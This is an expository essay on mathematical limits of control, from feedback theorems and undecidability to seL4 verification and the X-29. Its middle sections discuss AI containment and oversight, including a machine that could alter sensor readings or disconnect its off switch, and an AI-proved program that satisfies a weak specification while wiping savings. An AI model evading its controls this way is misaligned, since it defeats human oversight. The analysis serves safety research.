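Control theorists have derived the same requirement exactly for linear machines. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step, while an unpredictable disturbance pushes it by up to *B* in either direction. A sensor measures the deviation perfectly but can send the controller only one of *M* symbols per step. If the controller knows that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width *W*, growth stretches that interval to *aW* in one step. A message can at best narrow it to one of *M* equal parts, and the disturbance then widens it by 2*B*. The interval stays bounded only if *M* is greater than *a*.

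Under the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilize a machine only if it receives more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the machine's unstable growth factors. If the machine's deviation doubles at each step, the controller therefore needs more than one bit per step.

When growth is slower, a single bit per step can be enough to keep the deviation bounded. Let *a* be 1.5 and *B* be 1, and suppose that the deviation starts between −10 and 10. The sensor sends only the sign, and the controller pushes towards zero by 0.75 times the current bound. The bound shrinks from 10 to 8.5, then to about 7.4, and eventually approaches 4. With *a* at 1.9, it approaches 20. With *a* at 2, it grows by 1 every step.

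The scheme breaks down if an occasional disturbance is larger than *B*. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) fixed this in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* by using some of the one-bit messages to check whether the deviation is still inside the bound. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and enlarges the bound by a big factor at each step until the bound contains the deviation again. They proved that the minimum number of symbols is the smallest whole number greater than *a*. One bit is therefore enough for any growth factor below 2, which earlier work had left open, and exact doubling takes three symbols. For *a* = 1.5 and one-bit messages, the system can still be stabilized if slightly more than 58 per cent of the messages arrive, as long as the gaps are spread out.

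The theorem assumes that the controller has no special knowledge of where the machine starts. Kostina and colleagues give an exception. If there are no disturbances and the starting point lies on a Cantor set, made by repeatedly deleting the middle thirds of intervals, one bit per step can control a growth factor of 2.9. The controller already knows where the gaps are, so the sensor doesn't need to report them.

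Stabilizing a continuously running machine with an unstable pole *p* requires at least *p*/ln 2 bits of feedback a second. A pole of 6 per second requires about 8.7 bits a second, and a telephone modem of the 1960s could carry 300. The 25 cm stick with its mass at the top has a pole of 6.3 per second and requires about 9 bits a second. Yet by Stein's formula, a person balancing it amplifies disturbances at least fivefold at some frequency.

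These two results are compatible because the data-rate theorem only requires the deviation to stay finite, however large it is. Kostina and colleagues show that a fixed delay doesn't change the number of symbols needed, although it does raise the noise amplification in Leong and Doyle's bound. A communication link can carry many times the data rate the theorem requires and still leave the machine close to uncontrollable in practice. The number of bits is therefore not the main obstacle for most machines, but it becomes one when many machines share a narrow channel or when sending signals takes a lot of resources.

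### An optimal controller with no safety margin

So far the controller has been based on the machine's exact equations. Engineers know these equations only approximately, and a controller perfectly matched to a model can be very sensitive to differences between the model and the machine.

By the 1970s engineers had a standard method for designing the best controller for a linear machine with random noise, known as linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It combines the best estimate of the machine's state with the best response to that estimate, where "best" means the lowest average of squared errors and squared effort. When the controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal response keeps the loop stable even if the actuator is anywhere from just over half as strong as the model assumes to many times stronger. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (John Doyle, 1978) showed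 that when the controller has to estimate the state, no margin for such errors is guaranteed, however small.

Doyle's example is a machine with two state variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*, d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*.

The controller sets *u* and measures only *x*₁, with some noise. The disturbance *w* has strength *σ* relative to that noise, and the designer gives squared errors in *x*₁ + *x*₂ a weight *q* relative to squared effort. The optimal controller then has a response gain *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and an estimator gain *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). If the real actuator is *m* times as strong as the modeled one, the loop is stable only if 1 + (1 − *m*)*fd* is positive, among other conditions.

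If *q* and *σ* are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 10 and *m* must be below 1.01, so an actuator just over 1 per cent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. Another condition rules out any actuator less than 0.92 times as strong as expected. If *q* and *σ* rise to about 10,000, the upper tolerance is roughly one part in 10,000. The designer might have good reasons to choose such values, such as wanting small errors and expecting large disturbances.

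Doyle showed that optimality does not automatically provide robustness. Some LQG controllers do have ample margins, and a controller designed for more modest performance on the same machine can have them too. In later design methods, the engineer must state how wrong the model might be and include that in the calculation.

### A machine that nobody knows anything about

At the other extreme, the controller might start with no model at all. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied the simplest machine for which this is an interesting problem:

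*y*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t* + 1).

The controller sees the state *y* and chooses *u*, while the noise *w* stays within some unknown bound. The controller knows only that the steepness of *f* is at most some number *L*. If it knew *f* itself, it could set *u* = −*f*(*y*), leaving only the noise, however steep *f* was.

Because *f* may have jumps, Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* defines its steepness as the limit, as *α* goes to infinity, of the largest value of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)|/(|*x* − *y*| + *α*) over all pairs of points. The added *α* makes jumps of limited size irrelevant, so this is the slope of *f* on the largest scales. If *L* is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.914, some feedback law keeps the state bounded for every *f* in the class. At or above that number, every feedback law fails for some *f* in the class, even if the law is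 a program that learns, with perfect memory and unlimited computing power.

The number comes from a simple worst-case argument. Suppose there is no noise, and let *W* be the width of the range of states the machine has visited so far. Suppose also that the latest state lies a distance *d* beyond the previous edge of that range. The nearest earlier state is at that edge, so the controller can predict *f* at the latest state only to within *Ld*. It is safest to aim for the middle of the range. In the worst case, the next state lands *Ld* from the middle, which is *Ld* − *W*/2 beyond the edge.

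With *W* = 1 and *d* = 1, the successive overshoots for *L* = 2 are 1.5, 1.75, 1.375 and −0.06. The negative value means the state has fallen back inside the range, where the controller has data on both sides and its predictions improve. For *L* = 3, the overshoots are 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and they keep growing. The controller gains information at every step, but each new state is too far from the earlier ones for that information to help in time.

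In general, the next width is (*L* + ½) times the present width minus *L* times the previous one. For *L* above 1, the width can grow for ever exactly when *x*² − (*L* + ½)*x* + *L* = 0 has real solutions, which requires *L* to be at least 3/2 + √2. At that value the width still grows by about 70 per cent a step, so control is impossible there too. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls 3/2 + √2 the Xie–Guo constant and examines what replaces it when many such machines are connected.

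Any knowledge of *f* changes the limit. Xie and Guo consider a machine whose response at −*y* determines its response at *y*, for instance because *f* is symmetric. Each visit to a point then gives the controller the response at two points, and the threshold rises to 4.

Extra dimensions, by contrast, lower the threshold. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that a sharp threshold still exists when the state has *d* components that all affect one another. It is below 1.141 for 100 dimensions and below 1.02 for 1,000, and it approaches 1 as *d* increases. At the threshold, the controller fails even without noise. A machine with a steepness below 1 stays bounded with no control at all, so in 1,000 dimensions, feedback without prior knowledge can guarantee success only for machines at most 2 per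 cent steeper than those that don't need it.

That result is the most discouraging of these for controlling a complicated machine purely by trial and error, but engineers usually know more about *f*. They often know its general form but not its coefficients. Suppose that *f* is an unknown multiple of *y* to the power *b*. Guo shows that a controller that knows *b* can learn the multiple in time to control the machine if *b* is below 4, but not if it is 4 or more. The limit comes from noise, which leaves a small error in the estimate, and the high power of *y* magnifies the effect of that error at every step. Without noise, one measurement would reveal the multiple and there would be no limit on *b*.

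If the controller doesn't know *b* exactly either, the limit drops to 3√3/2, or about 2.6, according to *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026). This holds however narrow the range of possible exponents is. But if the controller knows the exponent is one of a finite list, the limit is 4 again. Uncertainty about how strongly the machine responds to *u* also reduces what feedback can achieve, as *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) shows for a related class of machines.

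All of these thresholds assume that the machine moves in discrete steps and that the controller can't act between them. For many machines, the length of a step is a design choice. Guo describes a machine that runs continuously while the controller measures it every *h* seconds. If the unknown response has a growth rate of up to *L* per second, control is possible when *Lh* is below ln 4, about 1.39, and impossible in general when *Lh* is above 7.53. The survey leaves open what happens between those values. Measuring more often can therefore compensate for greater uncertainty about the machine's response. With *L* at 10 per second, a measurement every tenth of a second is enough, but one every second generally is not.

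The thresholds also depend on *f* staying steep over an unlimited range. A bounded *f* has zero steepness by this definition, even if its bound is far above any safe level. Liu illustrates the 2.6 limit with a hydraulic damper, simulated in discrete steps. A real damper can only slow whatever it is attached to, so the runaway comes from the simulation, which overshoots at very high speeds. For a physical machine, the theorems are more useful as a warning about learning too slowly than as a source of exact numbers.

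A machine that keeps learning would have an *f* that changes over time. An unchanging *f* is a special case of a changing one, so a controller that had to handle both kinds would do no better than Xie and Guo's limit.

### Whether the controller must match the machine

These theorems depend on the variety of disturbances, the entropy of the state, the rate at which deviations grow, and the steepness of an unknown response. A very intelligent machine might score high or low on any of these, depending on what its controller is trying to achieve. None of the theorems contains a measure of intelligence, although some people take results like these to mean that a controller must be at least as complex, or as intelligent, as whatever it controls. Ashby's law in particular is popular in arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled.

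How much a controller has to know depends heavily on the goal. A person can switch off a computer without knowing what it was computing. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, an action that sends every state to the same final state removes all the entropy without any measurement. Getting the computer to do something useful and specific can take far more information.

Control can also pass through an intermediary. Ashby describes a controller C who only chooses the target, while a regulator R works to achieve it. If R is perfect, C has complete control over the outcome and needs no more signals than there are targets. For example, a householder can control the temperature by turning a dial, without knowing anything about the weather. Ashby also argued that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, however total it seemed, amounted to "just 1 man-power". That is fair if the dictator has to handle every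 disturbance personally. But a dictator with capable and obedient subordinates is in the position of C, and the limit then applies to the subordinates.

The example of C and R works only because Ashby stipulates that R must obey. Lei Guo similarly observed at the end of a 2019 lecture, *Feedback and Uncertainty*, that social and economic systems, and future "intelligent" engineering systems, may have objectives of their own and may not fit the traditional framework of control theory. A worst-case theorem such as Xie and Guo's covers a machine that responds in the way that is worst for the controller, but not one that can alter the sensor readings or disconnect the off switch, because the problem's definition fixes what the controller can measure and do.

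## Limits on predicting and checking programs

If a machine with its own objectives runs on software, its owners can read the program before they start it. Ideally, another program would do this for them and report whether the first will ever disconnect its off switch or do anything else they would regret. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can reliably answer even the simpler question of whether another program will ever stop.

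### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Running a program shows whether it halts only if it does stop, since a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes the text of any program and any input, and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program halts on that input.

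Suppose someone has written this checker. They can then easily write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops for ever if the checker's answer is "halts", and stops at once if the answer is "runs for ever".

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops if the checker's answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "loops". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. A faster or more sophisticated checker would fail too, because a new Contrary can be built around a copy of it.

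A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly in every case. One of the first examples was the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. The proof that it is undecidable assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states, so without new input it must either stop or start repeating itself within 2^*M* steps. But for one kilobyte of memory that is more than 10^2,400 steps, so this bound is of little practical use.

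### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, any property that depends only on a program's output for each input is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover the length of a program's text, which anyone can check by counting.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose we could always tell whether a program computes the squares of numbers. To find out whether some program *T* halts on an input *I*, we write a wrapper that takes a number, runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then returns the number's square. The wrapper computes squares if *T* halts on *I*, and never returns anything if *T* runs forever. So by checking whether the wrapper computes squares, we could tell whether *T* halts, which no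 checker can do for every *T*. The same method works for other properties if we replace squaring with a different final step.

### A program whose last step is harmful

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make harming people that final step. They represent a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the best human minds, as a program *R* that receives data *D* about the state of the world. To contain it, they require one function that determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people, and another that lets *R* run if and only if it would not.

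They define a program called HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then carries out an explicit harmful procedure. HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* halts, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. That part is correct. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can simulate any program on any input, and that *R*'s language includes an instruction that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

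The assumption is too weak for that conclusion. Suppose *R* simulates whatever program it receives, prints the result, and never uses the harmful instruction. *R* meets the assumption, yet the correct answer for every *D* is that *R* does no harm. An emulator that runs old video games is a fairly close real example. Harm becomes undecidable only if an arbitrary simulated program can determine whether the machine acts.

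HaltHarm also shows that preventing harm can be much easier than predicting it. Although it is impossible to predict in general whether HaltHarm will reach its last line, anybody can delete that line or set up the computer to refuse the instruction. Real harm is rarely so easy to identify. Whether a payment or an order for chemicals is harmful may depend on what people do afterwards, and in those cases preventing harm requires some prediction.

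### Building only what one can prove

The main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is that their theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, while designers only need to check the programs they build. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem can still be proved.

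Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 very small programs, each a Turing machine with five states, that nobody had yet proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration used a computer-checked proof to settle which five-state machines halt, but no general method can do this for machines of every size.

A designer can write a program together with a proof that it is safe. Such a proof may be extremely hard to find, but checking it is routine because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The designer then runs only programs whose proofs pass. This policy rejects many harmless programs, but it doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker can return "not shown" without deciding whether a program is harmful.

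Alfonseca and colleagues say that, in practice, people will have to accept some errors in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of any procedure that must give a verdict on every program. But the designer can make every error a refusal of a harmless program, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

They also anticipated and rejected the idea of restricting programs. Formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets a written specification, works in their view for train scheduling but not for superintelligence. A superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any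 program, but has reasons for choosing which ones.

People have proved the correctness of substantial programs written in general-purpose languages such as C, so the point about the language is weak. The point about the state of the world is stronger, because a proof of harmlessness would have to cover every way the world might respond to the machine. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when nothing about them is undecidable.

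In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that the theorem shows perfect containment to be fundamentally impossible. The paper's broader argument draws on Roman Yampolskiy's case against controllable AI. Haider also quotes Klein's remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour. Whether that is true depends on which aspects of the behaviour are unexpected. A chess program can surprise its author with every move, although a fairly simple proof shows that all its moves are legal.

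### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for restricting the machine because no verifier can tell whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They call a model aligned if its outputs satisfy a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output given the input. Their proof essentially restates Rice's theorem. They observe that designers can instead start from a few components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives an unlimited number of systems with that property.

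Halting is their main example of such a property. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, one can in principle run it on all 2^*L* inputs and submit every output to the judge. For an input of ten characters, or 80 bits, this would take about 38,000 years at a trillion checks a second. For 100 characters, there are more than 10^240 possible inputs. The question is decidable, but this method would take too long to answer it for inputs of these lengths.

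Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any it rejects with a harmless dummy output. This guarantees that the judge approves everything that leaves the system, without anyone needing to understand the network. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say defining the judge is the main difficulty.

The paper's title is somewhat too strong, because halting alone does not make other properties decidable. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program *T* for *n* steps, and misbehave only if *T* has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but finding out whether it ever misbehaves requires knowing whether *T* halts. An exhaustive check also needs a limit on input size, which the neural network in Melo and colleagues' example has. They say plainly that a machine can halt every time and still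 be misaligned.

Guaranteeing that an AI agent will stop also makes it somewhat less useful. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on each answer, and this loop may never end even if each call does. To restore the guarantee, Melo and colleagues would cap the number of steps or build in a gradual decline towards a final state, which they compare to mortality. An agent with such a cap can't run a power station indefinitely unless someone keeps restarting it, and a proof about one run may not cover a long series of them. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done or stop other programs it has started elsewhere.

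They also propose giving the machine a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, in which the penalty for continuing eventually outweighs any reward. But the machine will stop for this reason only if it tries to maximize that score, which is the kind of thing the verifier was supposed to check.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds directly to this argument. He or she grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed, finite system is safe, but adds that the search can be hopelessly long and that no single algorithm can decide this for all finite systems. For programs that rewrite themselves, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will keep a given safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour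 has stopped changing.

A designer can sometimes prove that a program will stay within a limit even if it keeps rewriting itself. Suppose a program can rewrite the part of itself that chooses a heater's power, but not the outer part that caps the power at 2,000 watts. One proof about the outer part then covers every future version of the program. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a designer can still choose a program that is easy to check.

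Haider raises a related difficulty from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that had to prove its successor's reasoning sound in this general sense before building it might never be able to build it. It could still prove something narrower, such as that the successor cannot exceed 2,000 watts. Gumbau Mezquita is more convincing on the drawbacks of requiring proofs. A machine that must prove each change safe has to wait while the proof is checked, and it has to give up safe changes whose proofs are too long.

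### A verified operating system kernel

A well-known example of a program with a proof is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It keeps other programs apart and controls their access to memory and devices. When seL4's developers completed their first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It was written entirely by hand, checked by computer, and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every line of verified code. By 2015 the proof files related to seL4 had grown to around 500,000 lines.

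The proof shows that the C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. For some versions of the kernel, further proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs, and show that a program running on the kernel can't change data without authorization. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is good evidence that proof works, because both kinds of code belong to the same system and have been in use together.

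The kernel's protection doesn't depend on predicting what programs will do. Even if nobody can tell whether a program will halt, the program still can't write to memory that the kernel hasn't given it. This provides some containment without a harm checker. But the kernel doesn't check whether a program uses its access harmfully, so a program with permission to send messages can send harmful ones.

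### What the proof takes for granted

The developers list the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include that:

- the assembly code is correct, and about 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a proper starting state;
- the hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- any device that can write directly to memory does not overwrite the kernel;
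- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers know the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. One program may be able to learn something about another from how long an operation takes. The secrecy proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

More work could remove several of these assumptions, and researchers have already verified assembly code and hardware management in other projects. But a proof about a real machine always depends on some assumption about the physical world, such as that no cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

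The specification can also be wrong. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof establishes exactly what people stated, which may not be what they meant. This problem is manageable for a kernel because engineers decide what each operation should do and can write it down.

The gap between what can be proved and what people want to know is much wider for a learned model. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. A designer can force the output to lie between 0 and 1 and easily prove that it always does, but that doesn't show that the network recognizes cats. To prove that, someone would first need a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and people train networks largely because they can't write such definitions. It is even harder to define a property such as "gives no harmful advice".

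Designers can still prove narrower things about a system that contains a learned model, such as which files it can change or how much power it can draw. Whether these proofs are enough depends on how much of the possible harm they rule out. A cap on power may rule out nearly all the harm a heater could do, but a limit on file access rules out very little of the harm a system could do by giving medical advice.

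### When AI writes the proofs

Verification has taken too much work for most software, at 27 lines of proof for each line of code. AI is quickly reducing that work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested a general coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on lemmas from Iris, a library for proving facts about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. A single lemma can take an expert hours or days. Without human help, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language.

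The experiment also shows how people can use a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The agent had up to thirty attempts at each lemma. The surrounding software rejected any attempt that skipped, altered or assumed the lemma, and the small core of the proof assistant Coq checked whether the remaining attempts were valid. A mistake by the AI, however confident, used up an attempt but could not be accepted as a proof.

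The lemmas, though, came from the people who wrote Iris. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which AI agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent fully solved 27 of the projects. People had reviewed all the specifications, but some errors remained until agents could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong.

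That method cannot catch a specification that is consistent but asks for too little. One example in Vero requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. A program that creates the account and also wipes out everyone else's savings meets this requirement, and an AI could supply a flawless proof for that program unless another specification forbids what it does.

AI can also produce large programs with no proof of correctness. The agents in *OSFoundry* (2026) generated a complete operating system that starts up and passes its functional tests, but nobody has proved that it is correct. When proofs take less work to produce, it is more reasonable to require one for software of this kind. People still have to decide what the software should do and test whether the hardware matches the proof's model of it.

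### The "Impossibility Sandwich"

Rice's theorem leaves room for any number of provably safe programs. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that no useful neural network can be among them. Yao compares the smallest complexity a network needs to be useful with the largest it can have and still be safe, claims that the first is far greater than the second, and calls this the "Impossibility Sandwich". The argument has four main premises:

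- Useful tasks involve a lot of information, so a useful network must be large.
- Networks of this type can approximate any continuous function, including very unstable ones.
- Real tasks require unstable functions, as adversarial examples show. These are inputs with tiny alterations that make a network give a badly wrong answer.
- In a network built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero, an input is catastrophic if it lies close to a boundary where a neuron switches on or off. Such inputs fill almost the whole input space as the network grows.

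Yao calculates that a network with two inputs can have at most about 0.00003 neurons if no more than 1 per cent of inputs are to be within 0.001 of catastrophe. Since even one neuron exceeds this limit, Yao infers that no non-trivial network is safe.

The heated room's thermostat shows the problem with this standard. Let a dial set the target temperature, let *u* be the power the thermostat calculates from the target and room temperatures, and let the heater supply between 0 and 2,000 watts. The heater's output is then ReLU(*u*) − ReLU(*u* − 2,000), a network with two inputs and two neurons. This network exceeds Yao's limit by a factor of about 70,000. Yet nothing breaks at the boundaries, where the heater reaches its minimum or maximum and its output stops changing. Crossing a ReLU boundary changes the slope of the output but doesn't make the output jump.

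The calculation itself is also wrong. In Yao's formula, the share of catastrophic inputs is at least 1 − exp(−0.35*C*/*δ*) for *C* neurons and disturbances of size *δ*, so smaller disturbances cause more failures, when they should cause fewer. With one neuron, the boundary is a straight line across the input space. If that space is a disc of radius 1, at most 0.13 per cent of it lies within 0.001 of the line. Seven neurons would therefore meet the 1 per cent standard. Yao is probably right that nearly every input in a very large network lies close to some boundary, but that doesn't make the input dangerous.

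The more general premises don't support the conclusion either. A family of networks can approximate unstable functions without every member being unstable, just as undecidable programs can exist without every program being undecidable. Adversarial examples are also poor evidence that the tasks are unstable. When a slightly altered picture of a cat fools a network, people still see a cat, so the correct answer hasn't changed and the instability is in the network.

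Yao concedes that the predicted failures are mostly latent, because ordinary inputs seldom trigger them. But adversarial examples do exist and are a good reason not to assume that a trained network will behave on untested inputs as it did in tests. Experiments on particular models are needed to find out how badly it may behave on them.

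## Flight tests of unstable aircraft

Engineers have checked Bode's integral against a full-sized research aircraft, the X-29, more thoroughly than they have checked most other limits on control. Stein used the X-29 to illustrate rate limits, and no pilot could have flown it for long without a computer. Its engineers measured its stability margins in flight, and NASA later revisited the calculation that had explained why those margins were thin.

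### Why Grumman built an unstable aircraft

An aircraft is stable in pitch if its lift acts behind its centre of gravity. When a gust raises the nose, the wings produce extra lift, which pushes the nose back down. If the lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose further up, much as gravity pulls a tilted stick further over.

Stability makes an aircraft less efficient. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift, so the wings have to carry that force as well as the aircraft's weight, and the tail adds to that weight. The X-29 had forward-swept wings and, instead of a horizontal tail, a pair of smaller surfaces called canards ahead of the wings. Grumman built two X-29s under an $87 million contract, and the first flew in December 1984, according to NASA.

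Stein explains that the X-29's designers wanted only slight instability, for efficiency near and above the speed of sound. But a wing's lift acts much further forward at subsonic speeds than at supersonic ones, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable above the speed of sound is far more unstable below it. At its worst, the X-29 had an unstable pole of about 6 per second, so a small pitching error doubled every 0.12 seconds. A 27 cm stick with its mass at the top topples at the same rate.

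### The calculation for the X-29

Stein estimated the available bandwidth by examining each hardware element. The motion sensors were good up to about 120 radians per second, the airflow over the control surfaces up to about 100, and the hydraulic actuators up to about 70. The lowest limits were at about 40, where the fuselage began to bend and the computers, which sampled 80 times a second, stopped passing signals reliably. The available bandwidth was therefore 40 radians per second, or 6.7 times the unstable pole, well below the recommended factor of ten.

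Spreading the cost evenly would give a sensitivity of exp(π*p*/*Ω*ₐ), or 1.60. But then the loop would enlarge even the slowest disturbances by 60 per cent, and the aircraft would be of little use. Stein therefore assumed that the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to a performance bandwidth, *Ω*₁, then stays at its peak *M* until *Ω*ₐ, and is 1 from there on. The area under ln *S* is *Ω*₁(ln *M* − 1) for the rising part and (*Ω*ₐ − *Ω*₁) ln *M* for the flat part. Setting the total equal to π*p* gives

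*M* = exp((π*p* + *Ω*₁)/*Ω*ₐ).

With *Ω*₁ at 3 radians per second, the exponent is (18.85 + 3)/40, or 0.546, and the peak is about 1.73.

Military specifications usually set a phase margin instead of a peak sensitivity. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that a loop can tolerate at the frequency where *L* has size 1. The standard was 45 degrees, together with a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means that the loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. A phase margin of *φ* makes the sensitivity 1/(2 sin(*φ*/2)) at the frequency where *L* has size 1, so a margin of 45 degrees requires a sensitivity of 1.31 there, while a sensitivity of 1.73 leaves only about 34 degrees. When Stein rounded off the corners of the assumed shape to get a loop that engineers could build, the margin was 35 degrees.

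The 35-degree figure depends on the sensitivity curve being flat. A designer could meet the 45-degree requirement by lowering the sensitivity to 1.31 near that one frequency, but the sensitivity would then have to rise at other frequencies, so the loop would be no more robust overall.

Several teams had worked on the X-29 with the best design software of the time, and none found an acceptable controller that met the standard. Stein recalled that they argued heatedly for years about what one team or another was doing wrong, and that a short calculation at the start could have prevented the argument. The aircraft flew only because the programme obtained relief from the standard.

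### Measuring the margins in flight

Engineers couldn't cut the X-29's control loop to measure it, because the aircraft needed the loop to stay in the air. Clarke, Burken and colleagues describe how the team measured it in flight instead in AGARD's *Active Control Technology* (1995), the proceedings of a conference held by NATO's aerospace research group. The pilot or a computer moved the controls back and forth, slowly at first, then faster. Engineers on the ground compared the signals entering and leaving the loop at each frequency, calculated *L*, and saw the margins on a screen almost immediately.

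At one low-altitude test point near the speed of sound, the margins were much lower than expected and below the minimum for flight testing. The team reduced the gain of the pitch loop, and the margins recovered. Eventually the aircraft had phase margins above 22.5 degrees and gain margins above 3 decibels at every speed and altitude it flew. These flight-test minimums are half the military figures. Stein also found that the loop derived from the integral closely matched measurements from two flight tests.

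The lower margins may have mattered to pilots. In the same AGARD volume, Moorhouse and Citurs describe a modified F-15 fighter whose designers kept to margins of 45 degrees and 6 decibels. During flight tests, pilots complained that the nose kept "ringing" after they moved the stick, and the data showed that the gain margin had fallen to about 3 decibels. Changing the gains restored both the margin and the damping. Moorhouse and Citurs conclude that margins of 22.5 degrees and 3 decibels would have been unacceptable in their programme.

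Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, explain that the X-29's designers put robustness ahead of handling because the aircraft was unstable and their models were uncertain. After correcting the models with flight data, engineers adjusted the gains and doubled the aircraft's pitch acceleration, from 16 to 32 degrees per second squared. Clarke and colleagues report that pilots noticed a marked improvement, but that the stability margins were slightly smaller and the control surfaces had to move more. One would expect this kind of trade-off from Bode's integral.

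A separate and more alarming problem involved the X-29's air pressure readings. The flight computer set its gains partly from air pressure, measured by one probe on the nose and two on the sides. After an early software change, it used the nose probe's reading whenever that was within a set tolerance of the middle of the three readings. The tolerance was so wide that a faulty nose probe could pass the check and shift the gains far enough to make the aircraft unstable. Clarke and colleagues report that the X-29 had been flying for almost three years before the team found and fixed this.

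The two aircraft made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, according to Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), and both are now on display. (HistoryNet gives 422 flights.) The flights show that people can build a controller for a machine this unstable. They are weaker evidence of safety, because even if the flights were independent and equally risky, 374 without a loss would be compatible with a loss rate of about one in 125 flights.

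### Where the 40 radians per second came from

Grauer, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, wanted to use the same calculation for a newer aircraft and first checked it on the X-29. He programmed six detailed models that NASA had published in 1992. They cover three flight conditions, each with the main digital control laws and with the simpler analogue backup laws, and include the actuators, sensors, filters and time delays. In the table, the formula uses 40 radians per second for *Ω*ₐ and 3 for *Ω*₁.

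| Flight condition | Control laws | Unstable pole (per second) | Peak *S* from the formula | Peak *S* in the model | Phase margin in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach, Mach 0.26 | Main | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 49° |
| Landing approach, Mach 0.26 | Backup | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 46° |
| Mach 0.70 at 20,000 ft | Main | 2.86 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 45° |
| Mach 0.70 at 20,000 ft | Backup | 3.05 | 1.37 | 1.7 | 39° |
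| Mach 0.90 at 8,000 ft | Main | 5.12 | 1.61 | 2.7 | 35° |
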